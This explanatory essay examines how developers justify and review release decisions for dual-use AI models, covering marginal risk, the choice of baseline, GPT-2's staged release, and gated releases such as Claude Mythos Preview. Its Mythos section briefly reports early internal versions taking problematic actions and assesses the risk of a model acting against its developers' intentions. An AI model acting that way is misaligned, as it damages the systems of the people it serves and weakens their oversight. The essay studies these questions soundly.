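# Should the decision to release dual-use AI research be justified in writing, and reviewed by whom?

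## What is being decided when dual-use AI research is released?

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Much ordinary AI research fits this description because the same system can often serve both. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of language models, which people can adapt to correct grammar and translate, or to write spam and phishing messages. Biologists, cryptographers and computer security researchers argued about how much of such work to publish long before AI researchers did. The argument broke out in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. It returned in 2026, when developers restricted some powerful models to approved users.

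A release decision is the choice of what to make available, to whom and when. A release rationale is a written statement of the reasons for that choice. Those reasons may have shaped the choice, or someone may have written them afterwards to defend it, which makes them a post hoc justification. The document can look the same in both cases. To judge it, a reader needs to know what the options were and what the reasons needed to establish.

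### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

An AI project usually produces several things that its developers could release separately: the idea, the paper that sets out the method and results, the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, and the weights. The weights are the long list of numbers that training produces and, with a little code, they amount to the working model. A developer can also withhold all of these and let people use the model over the internet, which gives them access without a copy.

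Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these items help different people. A strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code matters more to less skilled people, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter to anyone who cannot afford to train a model. A laboratory that publishes the paper but withholds the model has therefore chosen who benefits as well as how much they benefit.

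People also disagree about which item is dangerous. In May 2020, OpenAI published the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, but kept the weights. According to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, some researchers thought this was the wrong way round. They thought the paper was the risky part because it showed everyone how much a model gains from size alone, and so sped up the whole field. OpenAI's staff had discussed that worry, and the company delayed its papers on the subject by some months.

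Between full publication and complete withholding lies a long range of options, and Solaiman arranges them in six levels:

- a fully closed system;
- staged release, meaning weaker versions first and stronger ones later, with time between to look for misuse;
- a model hosted on the developer's servers;
- access through a programming interface that other software can call;
- downloadable weights;
- a fully open system, with training data and documentation included.

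The list is slightly awkward because staging concerns time, while the other levels concern depth of access. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides every release into content, timing and distribution, which makes it easier to see how these choices can be combined. For example, a developer could give weights to twenty security firms in March and to the public in June. Under this division, gated release, which gives access only to approved users or only through a controlled service, is a choice about distribution.

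Only some of these steps can be reversed. While a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can update filters, watch for misuse, cancel accounts or shut the model down. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, because the developer then loses all of these powers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can take down the file, but existing copies survive and users can pass them on. A developer can therefore open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

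Restricting downloads to approved users does not make a release reversible. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in March 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as proof of how hard such limits are to enforce. Models offered only as a hosted service can also leak. According to Solaiman, the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company put it online in 2022. Ideas and papers are as irrevocable as weights, since nobody can make a reader forget a method. Only withholding leaves every other choice open, though honest users cannot recover the time they lose.

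For a model near the frontier, the decision is often which release channels to use and in what order. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as an example. The model's developer, Z.AI, first had vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's description of its own conduct.

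### Why publication is the default

Most AI researchers never have to decide any of this, because the customs of their field settle it in advance. Stephen Hilgartner, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, calls such customs a knowledge-control regime, meaning a set of rules and habits about who may know or use what. In his definition, which Shevlane quotes, such a regime "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Examples include patents, military classification and a therapist's duty of confidence.

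A regime can spread knowledge as well as restrict it. *Reordering life* (Garcia Sancho Sanchez, 2018), a review of Hilgartner's book of the same name about the Human Genome Project, describes two of the project's rules. The Bermuda Principles of 1996 put sequence data into the public domain immediately. A 2003 agreement at Fort Lauderdale gave the centres that contributed data the first right to publish on it.

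Shevlane applies the concept to AI, where the central regime is the conference paper. Authors submit about eight pages, and other researchers judge the scientific merit. Once the paper is out, nobody owns what it contains, and its authors can demand only a citation. Employers hire and promote researchers based on these papers. Authors are also informally expected to upload their code and weights, partly so that others can check the results. Because no part of this arrangement addresses harm to outsiders, AI systems leave the laboratory with what Shevlane calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity".

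One consequence is that researchers have to justify withholding a model but not releasing one. Their colleagues expect release, so withholding breaks a norm.

Shevlane found that people who tried to bring risk into the regime tended to start from what they could control and then identify that as the source of danger. Large models are expensive to reproduce, so withholding their weights works for a time. Conference papers already had to pass reviewers, so papers became subject to ethical review. A written justification that focuses on weights may therefore reflect what the developer could withhold more than where the danger lay.

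Openness was never an absolute default, since few researchers publish everything needed to rerun their work, often for practical or commercial reasons, as Whittlestone and Ovadya note. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that the default has also weakened, with large companies closing their most powerful language models while models under six billion parameters stayed mostly open. University groups still customarily release their work openly, but companies that sell access to their models customarily keep them closed. When such a company cites safety as its reason, that reason deserves suspicion, as any reason does when it coincides with the company's financial interest.

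### What the reasons have to establish

To address security, a rationale has to show whether a release helps people who would cause harm more than it helps people who would prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe break that comparison into factors.

How much a release helps attackers depends first on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would get the knowledge anyway by discovering it themselves or sharing it with each other. It also depends on their capacity to absorb and apply the research. They have to notice and understand it, and they may also need money and skills that the publication does not supply. Some defensive knowledge is easy to use for attack. For example, people can learn from a detector's design how to evade it.

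An attacker skilled enough to use a result is often skilled enough to have found it. Publication therefore most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The common argument for release, that hostile states could build the technology themselves, fails even if they could, because it doesn't apply to the larger number of people with less talent and less computing power.

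Defenders gain little from a warning if they already know about the problem. Otherwise, their gain depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether one exists, and how easily it can be distributed.

Software flaws do well on these tests because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace every lock in master-key systems across the world. Nuclear weapons design does worst, since a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

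Shevlane and Dafoe argue tentatively that AI is less like software flaws than AI researchers assume. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which nobody can patch at scale. For example, criminals once faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by how they sound. Automated detection is of limited help because attackers can run their output through the detector and keep whatever it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

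That conclusion dates from 2020, when fake text and fake voices were the main worry. AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, a field where disclosure used to favour defence. Zhang doubts that this restores the old presumption in favour of openness, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender must cover every possible route, and early polling of experts leans towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors have held up better than their conclusion, but they cover only security. They leave out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so a release can fail their test and still be worth making.

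### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues made the idea central to the debate about open weights, the model parameters that anyone can download. An analyst using their six-step method identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk, describes existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk the open model adds, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

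When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analyses found that open image models had added considerably to the production of sexual images of real people without their consent, but that the added risk looked low for automated discovery of software flaws. The second finding dates from February 2024 and has not held up well. By 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns. Kapoor and colleagues also say their method cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits or account for what is lost by not releasing.

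An example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much the word "added" matters. A laboratory has a model that finds flaws in widely used software, and it counts benefit and harm in the same arbitrary units over one year. Open weights bring honest users 10 units of benefit a month. Attackers who have the model cause 30 units of harm a month until defenders have fixed the flaws it finds, and 4 units a month afterwards. Defenders need three months to fix the flaws once they get the model. If the laboratory delays public release by three months, it gives defenders the model privately in the meantime. Gated access preserves 6 of the 10 units of monthly benefit and allows 1 unit of harm.

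| Invented example | Benefit over 12 months | Harm over 12 months | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate open release | 12 × 10 = 120 | (3 × 30) + (9 × 4) = 126 | −6 |
| Open release after three months | 9 × 10 = 90 | 9 × 4 = 36 | 54 |
| Gated access | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 1 = 12 | 60 |

Gated access wins narrowly in the table, which assumes that attackers have no other source of help. Let *m* be the share of the harm that would not have happened without this release. The totals become 120 − 126*m* for immediate release, 90 − 36*m* for delayed release and 72 − 12*m* for gated access. If a rival's free model already gives attackers four-fifths of the same help, *m* is 0.2 and the totals are about 95, 83 and 70. The order has reversed, with immediate release now best, even though the model being released is the same. Gated access is best when *m* is above three-quarters, delayed release when it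 is between one-third and three-quarters, and immediate release when it is below one-third.

The case for the delay also depends on defenders being able to fix something. If they cannot, harm stays at 30 units a month, so immediate release yields 12 × (10 − 30*m*) and delayed release yields 9 × (10 − 30*m*). If 10 − 30*m* is positive, the laboratory should release at once, and if it is negative, the laboratory should not release openly at all, so waiting is never the best choice in this case. Anyone justifying a delay therefore has to explain what somebody will do with the time.

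The totals do not account for irreversibility. A laboratory that restricts access to its model can still release it later if it turns out to be wrong about *m*, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall them. This is a reason to demand better evidence for a low *m* than for a high one.

### The choice of baseline

The decision depends heavily on *m*, and *m* depends on what the laboratory compares its model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. In the invented example, comparing the model with the world before modern AI might put *m* near 1 and favour gating, while comparing it with the rival's free model puts *m* at 0.2 and favours release. Both calculations are correct.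 If the laboratory releases its model, the rival can cite that release as its own baseline next year.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how judging risk relative to competitors' models can lead to a "boiling frog" pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 already referred to this kind of comparison, openly or by implication. They doubt that a company can reliably judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside. Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever rivals have done.

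When a release can't be reversed, developers may rely even more on comparing the model with what is already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers explain that they gave more weight than before to what the model added to existing technology, because so little can be done after an open-weight release. They compared the model with others that people could already use, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

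Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude part of this reasoning. Researchers often say that somebody else will soon publish the same result, or that the literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe say a researcher should instead ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the point more bluntly, comparing the practice to a virus laboratory that excuses its poor security by pointing to another laboratory's. A commenter replied that if each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building a lethal system and a 10% chance of having made it safe, the chance of disaster is about 89%, compared with about 86% for two developers. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points, which is true but does not justify all three proceeding.

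So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Comparing a release with what already exists predicts what the release will change, and a rationale that ignored this comparison would exaggerate the effect. But the comparison cannot show that the resulting level of danger is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says companies or regulators should set a stable level of tolerable risk before anyone measures increases against it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the increase should be stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Neither practice is standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the lack of a shared baseline across organisations as an unsolved problem.

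### Who sees the reasons, and who can refuse

Even an excellent rationale can have no effect. Its influence depends on four things that are easily confused: whether anyone wrote the reasons down, whether the public can read them, whether someone other than the authors reviewed them, and whether that reviewer could block the release. These vary independently. A company can write a candid memo and keep it private, or publish a long explanation that no outsider checked before the launch. Google, in a 2019 policy that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, promised to review research for potential abuse before sharing it, which meant the company would review its own work.

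*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a named committee complete and sign a five-part form whenever it restricts a piece of research. The form would cover who could misuse the work and how, how likely and how large the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure applies, and a date or condition for reconsidering. A public log would record the restriction, the signatories and the kinds of material withheld, but the sensitive content would stay private, so the reasons would be only partly public. If anyone contested the restriction, a new committee would review it, with at least half of its members having had no part in the original decision. The procedure applies only to restrictions, so the old imbalance would remain, with a signed form required to withhold research but not to publish it.

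A binding reviewer can stop or change a release, while an advisory reviewer gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, recommended against publishing two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. This recommendation was advisory, but it was influential because the government backed it.

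Reviewers' binding power may also cover less than it appears to. A conference can reject a paper, and the authors cannot overrule it. But AI researchers often post their papers on a public preprint server while the conference is still deciding, and conferences generally tolerate this. The rejection then keeps the paper out of the conference programme, but the research has already been released.

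## Did the written reasons for GPT-2's staged release guide it?

GPT-2 is a good case for distinguishing reasons that shaped a release from reasons written to defend it, because OpenAI explained itself in public at each step and an outside researcher later interviewed some of the people involved. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model continued with a coherent nine-paragraph news article. OpenAI built the model in four sizes and released them over nine months in 2019, smallest first.

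| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had published beforehand that bore on this step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A 2018 charter predicting that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing |
| May | 355 million | A promise to discuss its strategy again in six months |
| August | 774 million | A hope that research would give it the confidence to release larger models, and a promise of a fuller analysis |
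| November | 1.5 billion | A plan to release in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed it |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so accounts of the episode use both sets of figures.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI first explained its release decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), posted on 14 February. The company released the smallest model, a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing.

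OpenAI did not estimate how likely any of this was, or how much GPT-2 would add to what people could already do. Its evidence was mainly samples that staff had chosen by hand, and it said that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but expected the restrictions to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. It did not name any later stages or say what findings would lead it to release the rest.

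Shevlane's thesis gives a partial view of how OpenAI staff reached this decision. It draws on 42 interviews with 37 people from universities and industry, held between 2019 and 2021. Most of the researchers Shevlane emailed never answered, and those who did probably cared more than their colleagues about AI risk or publication. Shevlane also lacked free access to OpenAI, so the account of its internal discussions relies on the memories of a few staff members, chiefly a senior one with the pseudonym Cameron.

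Cameron described staff growing uneasy over a year of playing with the model. Some colleagues urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while in an airport, and sent samples to colleagues, noting which ones had come out on the first attempt. The samples alarmed people more than anything before them.

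Staff also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron expected the field to need different publication customs within about five years and thought it should start practising while the stakes were low. Google's work then affected the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others assumed Google would release such models in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

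If Cameron's memory is right, OpenAI was worried about misuse before it made the decision and did not invent the worry later as a defence. It also said openly that it wanted to change the field's habits. But the reasons it gave in February left out the race with Google, which helps to explain why it acted when it did.

### How withholding became staging

In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model and began calling its approach staged release. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) presents this as a change from the company's earlier decision to withhold the full model.

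OpenAI listed what it had considered:

- how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model;
- how much human work that took;
- when others were likely to replicate the model;
- signs of use, both observed and inferred;
- demonstrations of possible misuse;
- demand for good uses;
- the advice of experts.

The written justification for GPT-2's staged release listed factors but did not rank or weigh them, or set a level at which any of them would stop a release, so nobody could have used the list to predict the decision.

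OpenAI mainly argued that the medium model, though riskier than the small one, was much less risky than the full one, and that many groups could already train something like it. The second is a marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI wrote that the spread of replication had informed its decision. After three months of watching the small model, it reported little except that it was pleased with the number of positive uses. According to Cameron, a colleague on the policy team had pointed out in April, only weeks before the medium model came out, that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" in the research required for good decisions.

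OpenAI also began sharing the two largest models privately with outside researchers, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect its output. The partners could inform OpenAI's decisions but not veto them. In May, the company wrote that it hoped such research "will give us the confidence to publish larger models", so it was already writing as if it would eventually release them.

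In August, six months after the first announcement, OpenAI published its most substantial evidence. In the Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

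Detection methods also fell short. OpenAI thought that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s, and did worse once someone had trained the model further on new text. Detectors need such high accuracy because people write most of the text they would check. If 10,000 out of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 human-written posts, so only about one flag in six would be correct, compared with about nine in ten at 99.9% accuracy.

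OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement. According to MIT Technology Review, the company did so because it had found no attempts at malicious use and several beneficial uses, including tools that completed programmers' code and corrected grammar. The decision may have been reasonable, but two of the company's main findings were reasons for caution, and the announcement did not explain why the others outweighed them.

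The same announcement contained the closest thing in the episode to a re-evaluation condition, which is a date or event set in advance that reopens a release decision. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could plausibly change this. It did not specify which findings or how much misuse would change the plan.

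### Staging depends on everyone else

Withholding a model delays misuse only until someone else releases an equivalent, and Shevlane explains why AI researchers find that hard to prevent. One leading conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Universities, which produce more than half of such papers, have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so the methods for copying a new model are mostly public. The computing needed to train GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and Google gave it free to several of the people who copied the model. One of them told Shevlane that Google wanted to show how easily its chips could train large models.

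Some companies did hold back, but apparently not because OpenAI's reasons had convinced them that GPT-2 was dangerous. Hugging Face, an AI start-up that strongly favoured openness, announced that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that anything else would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs limited its release out of respect for colleagues, but said that people overrated the danger of fake news. The chipmaker Nvidia published code for a much larger model but withheld the weights, which Cameron put down to fear of bad publicity.

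The same is true of Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. The work took him about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of Google's computing, and he thought the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and described the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards release.

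He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligent AI. The researcher told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need the freedom to hold back something dangerous without being ridiculed. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. It later proved weaker than he had thought. The argument about precedent persuaded him after OpenAI's main published reason, the possible misuse of GPT-2, had not.

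The strongest challenge to OpenAI's reasoning came from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in late May. Trained on news articles, it could write a fake one from a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team had first asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2, but built its own model after OpenAI offered only a demonstration version of a smaller model, without the weights.

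Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders need to study a model to prepare for it. The team had adapted Grover into a detector that recognised text from models of its kind, and published detectors of every size. It did not publish the largest text generator at first, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked them up on Google. The team released that generator publicly in September, because other large models were available by then.

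Shevlane accepts that researchers should have had more access but doubts that detection alone is enough. A detector helps only if websites run their text through it and readers care about the result, and future models may write text that no software can distinguish from a person's. OpenAI's detection figures support this doubt, but they do not show that withholding the model was better, since a developer could have given the weights to many more researchers under contract.

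Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, ended OpenAI's temporary monopoly. They too had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. They publicly released a full-size model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI stated that nobody had yet done so. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of it on failed variations, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000.

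In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. Before the release, its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with companies and charities among its members. The Partnership's staff gave them a list of questions and asked them, for example, to imagine regretting publication a year later and explain why. Salesforce answered the questions but told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The staff did not recommend release, and did not think it was their role to recommend anything. Salesforce nevertheless presented the consultation in its paper as an alternative to self-governance. The researchers had written down their reasons, but outsiders could not read the full answers, and none of the reviewers had the power to refuse the release.

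Shevlane judges staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download something comparable to the full GPT-2.

### The final release

OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November. The Cornell researchers had by then scored the credibility of each model's text out of 10, giving the full model 6.91, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 355-million model 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the small gain over the 774-million model, which it had released in August, made it more inclined to release the full one. This is the clearest link between a measurement and a decision in any of its announcements.

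The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the baseline was a model OpenAI itself had released eleven weeks earlier. The larger increase, 0.65 points, came between the May and August models, and OpenAI's August announcement did not mention it. The "boiling frog" pattern can therefore arise within one developer's staged release as well as between competitors.

Other results were less favourable. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda by producing versions for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. It published the detector anyway, acknowledging that this would also help people evade it. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2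 for spam and phishing.

OpenAI gave two further reasons. It said the full model would help researchers detect its output, which was close to what the Grover team had argued in May. It also said that, although larger models had appeared since August, it had continued with its "original staged release plan" so that the field would have one complete example to learn from.

The word "original" is not quite accurate, since the February announcement had no stages in it. The explanation also fits poorly with Cameron's admission that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI mentioned those models in its announcement only to explain why it had kept to its timetable.

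By then, few people seem to have expected the partners' research to change anything. On 24 October, the law professor Crootof (2019) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that the full version would appear "any day now". Crootof had discussed the article with two OpenAI staff members.

### The critics and the argument from precedent

Many researchers suspected from the start that OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had briefed journalists before other scientists could examine the model, and it was raising money as it moved away from being a non-profit. The suspicion is hard to dispel because, as Shevlane points out, a laboratory that says its model is unusually dangerous also implies that the model is unusually capable.

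Critics also thought the evidence of danger was weak. On a standard test of how well a model predicts text, GPT-2 scored 17.48 against a previous record of 18.3 (lower is better). One researcher joked that a difference of 0.8 had apparently made it dangerous. The joke was fair as a comment on method, since GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of earlier systems. But a small change in a test score can accompany a large change in what people can do with a model, and Shevlane thinks the quality of GPT-2's writing was new.

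A more practical complaint was that withholding the model stopped other scientists from checking and studying it. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. A researcher who favoured openness conceded to Shevlane that if open study reveals that people can misuse a model, they will already have it.

Opinion was less polarised than the jokes suggest. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the first announcement, set out a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release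 had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

OpenAI also cited the need for precedent in its own reply. Clark told MIT Technology Review that people who hope to build far more powerful systems will need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that if there are none, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Crootof credits the company with starting a useful debate. She also thinks that publishing reasons gives some protection against pretexts, because outsiders can criticise a laboratory whose reasons are not credible. Outsiders did criticise OpenAI's reasons, but this did not visibly change its timetable.

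Setting a precedent for careful release is a good reason to try staging once, but it gives little help in deciding whether to go ahead with any particular stage, because the developer sets the precedent by completing every stage, whatever its partners find. The precedent would be more useful if the developer stopped the release at some stage, or at least said what would have made it stop.

### What nine months of staging tested

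The written concern about misuse did affect the first decision. Without that concern, OpenAI would probably have released everything in February, as was customary. It accepted a good deal of ridicule for not doing so. It is much harder to find a later decision that the evidence altered. OpenAI's announcements do not describe any finding that postponed or cancelled a stage or changed its terms. Replication and the timetable explain the length of the delay better than the concern about misuse does.

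That does not prove that OpenAI would have ignored bad news. The condition it set in August covered malicious use, and it saw none. But it had little chance of seeing any, because it could not monitor downloaded copies the way it later monitored the use of GPT-3. The last interval between releases was only eleven weeks, and a competent propagandist would not have advertised using GPT-2. The condition also covered partners' findings, and the Middlebury group did find that extremists could adapt the model. Since OpenAI had never defined a disqualifying result, nobody can tell whether this finding came close to one.

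The design was also flawed because the absence of misuse of a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one. OpenAI released the smaller models first because they could not reliably write coherent text, the ability it feared in the full model. In November, it acknowledged that misuse would become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent.

A staged release in 2026 can avoid this flaw by widening the audience in steps instead of increasing the model's size. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, so its security partners tested the same system that the public would later receive. Their tests can guide the release only if the developer decides beforehand which results would lead it to keep the weights private.

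## Do the published reasons for gated release match the decisions?

A developer that releases a model to more people in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, has to limit the danger at each stage. It can approve only some users. It can admit everyone but add safeguards to the public version, usually classifiers, which are programs that read requests and block the dangerous ones. Or it can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less of it, and then release the model widely. Removing data doesn't restrict who can use the model, but developers cite it as a reason that wide release is safe, so it needs the same scrutiny as the other two methods.

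These methods lower different terms in a rough estimate of the harm a release adds, *N* × *f* × *d*, where *N* is the number of harmful requests people make, *f* is the share that gets past the safeguards, and *d* is the average harm the model adds when a request succeeds. Approving users lowers *N*, classifiers lower *f*, and removing data lowers *d*. In practice the three interact, since attackers who are good at evading safeguards probably do more damage too. Still, each rationale needs different evidence. A developer that approves users has to show that its vetting works, one that relies on classifiers has to report how often testers beat them, and one that removes data has to measure what the model can still do.

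### The GPT-3 interface and the LLaMA leak

Instead of publishing GPT-3's weights, OpenAI sold access to the model through a programming interface, which it opened in June 2020 to people it approved from a waiting list. Its announcement gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, crediting progress on safety. OpenAI openly listed the commercial reason first, but a reader could not tell whether the safety reason would have been enough without the commercial one.

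In early 2023 Meta gave the LLaMA weights only to researchers it approved case by case, and it gave preventing misuse as a reason. In March someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. In July Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. In 2026 Anthropic and Google gave approved users access to their most powerful models without handing over the weights, so those users could not leak them.

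### How Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, includes a section on how the company made its release decision. The card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not putting on general sale.

The first restriction applied to Anthropic's own staff. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that the model might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

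Anthropic then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to find and fix flaws, but a general release would also make it available to attackers. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which offered the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. The partners' version still had classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, so Anthropic combined two forms of gating.

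By this account, the finding came before the decision and shaped it. Anthropic chose partners who could repair the software at risk and limited them to the work that justified their access. A general worry about a powerful model would not explain either choice. In the card's abstract, Anthropic attributes the restriction to the model's "large increase in capabilities", but in the introduction it attributes the restriction largely to cybersecurity, which fits the decision better.

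The release section, though, does not include the date of the decision, an estimate of the harm that general release would have caused, a test result that would have led Anthropic to release the model to everyone, or a condition for re-evaluation. Anthropic wrote only that it was learning from the model while developing the next generation of general-access models and their safeguards.

A 24-hour review is also short for a model whose behaviour the company did not yet know. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. It also described a few problematic actions by early internal versions. Still, Anthropic did treat internal use as a separate release decision and reviewed the model first, which matters because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it.

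### A decision from outside the written policy

According to a footnote in the card, the decision to restrict release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's written framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's conclusions under the policy, by contrast, gave little reason to restrict release. It judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel ones to be low even if it released the model to everyone. It judged the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the policy's threshold for speeding up AI research, though it was less confident of this than for any previous model. None of these conclusions concerned cyberattacks, which Anthropic covered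 in a separate chapter.

Someone who had read only the policy assessment would therefore have expected a general release. Anthropic's earlier cards put the assessment under the heading "Release decision process", which encouraged readers to rely on it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic changed the heading, explaining that it had not released the model and that the assessment also informs other choices, such as whether to continue training. The new heading is more accurate, but it also means that the reasons for a release can now be separate from the written framework.

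In Anthropic's favour, no list of dangers written in advance will be complete. Anthropic treated its policy as a minimum and kept Mythos Preview off sale when a test result alarmed it, although the policy did not require this. That is better than treating a written policy as permission to sell anything it doesn't restrict.

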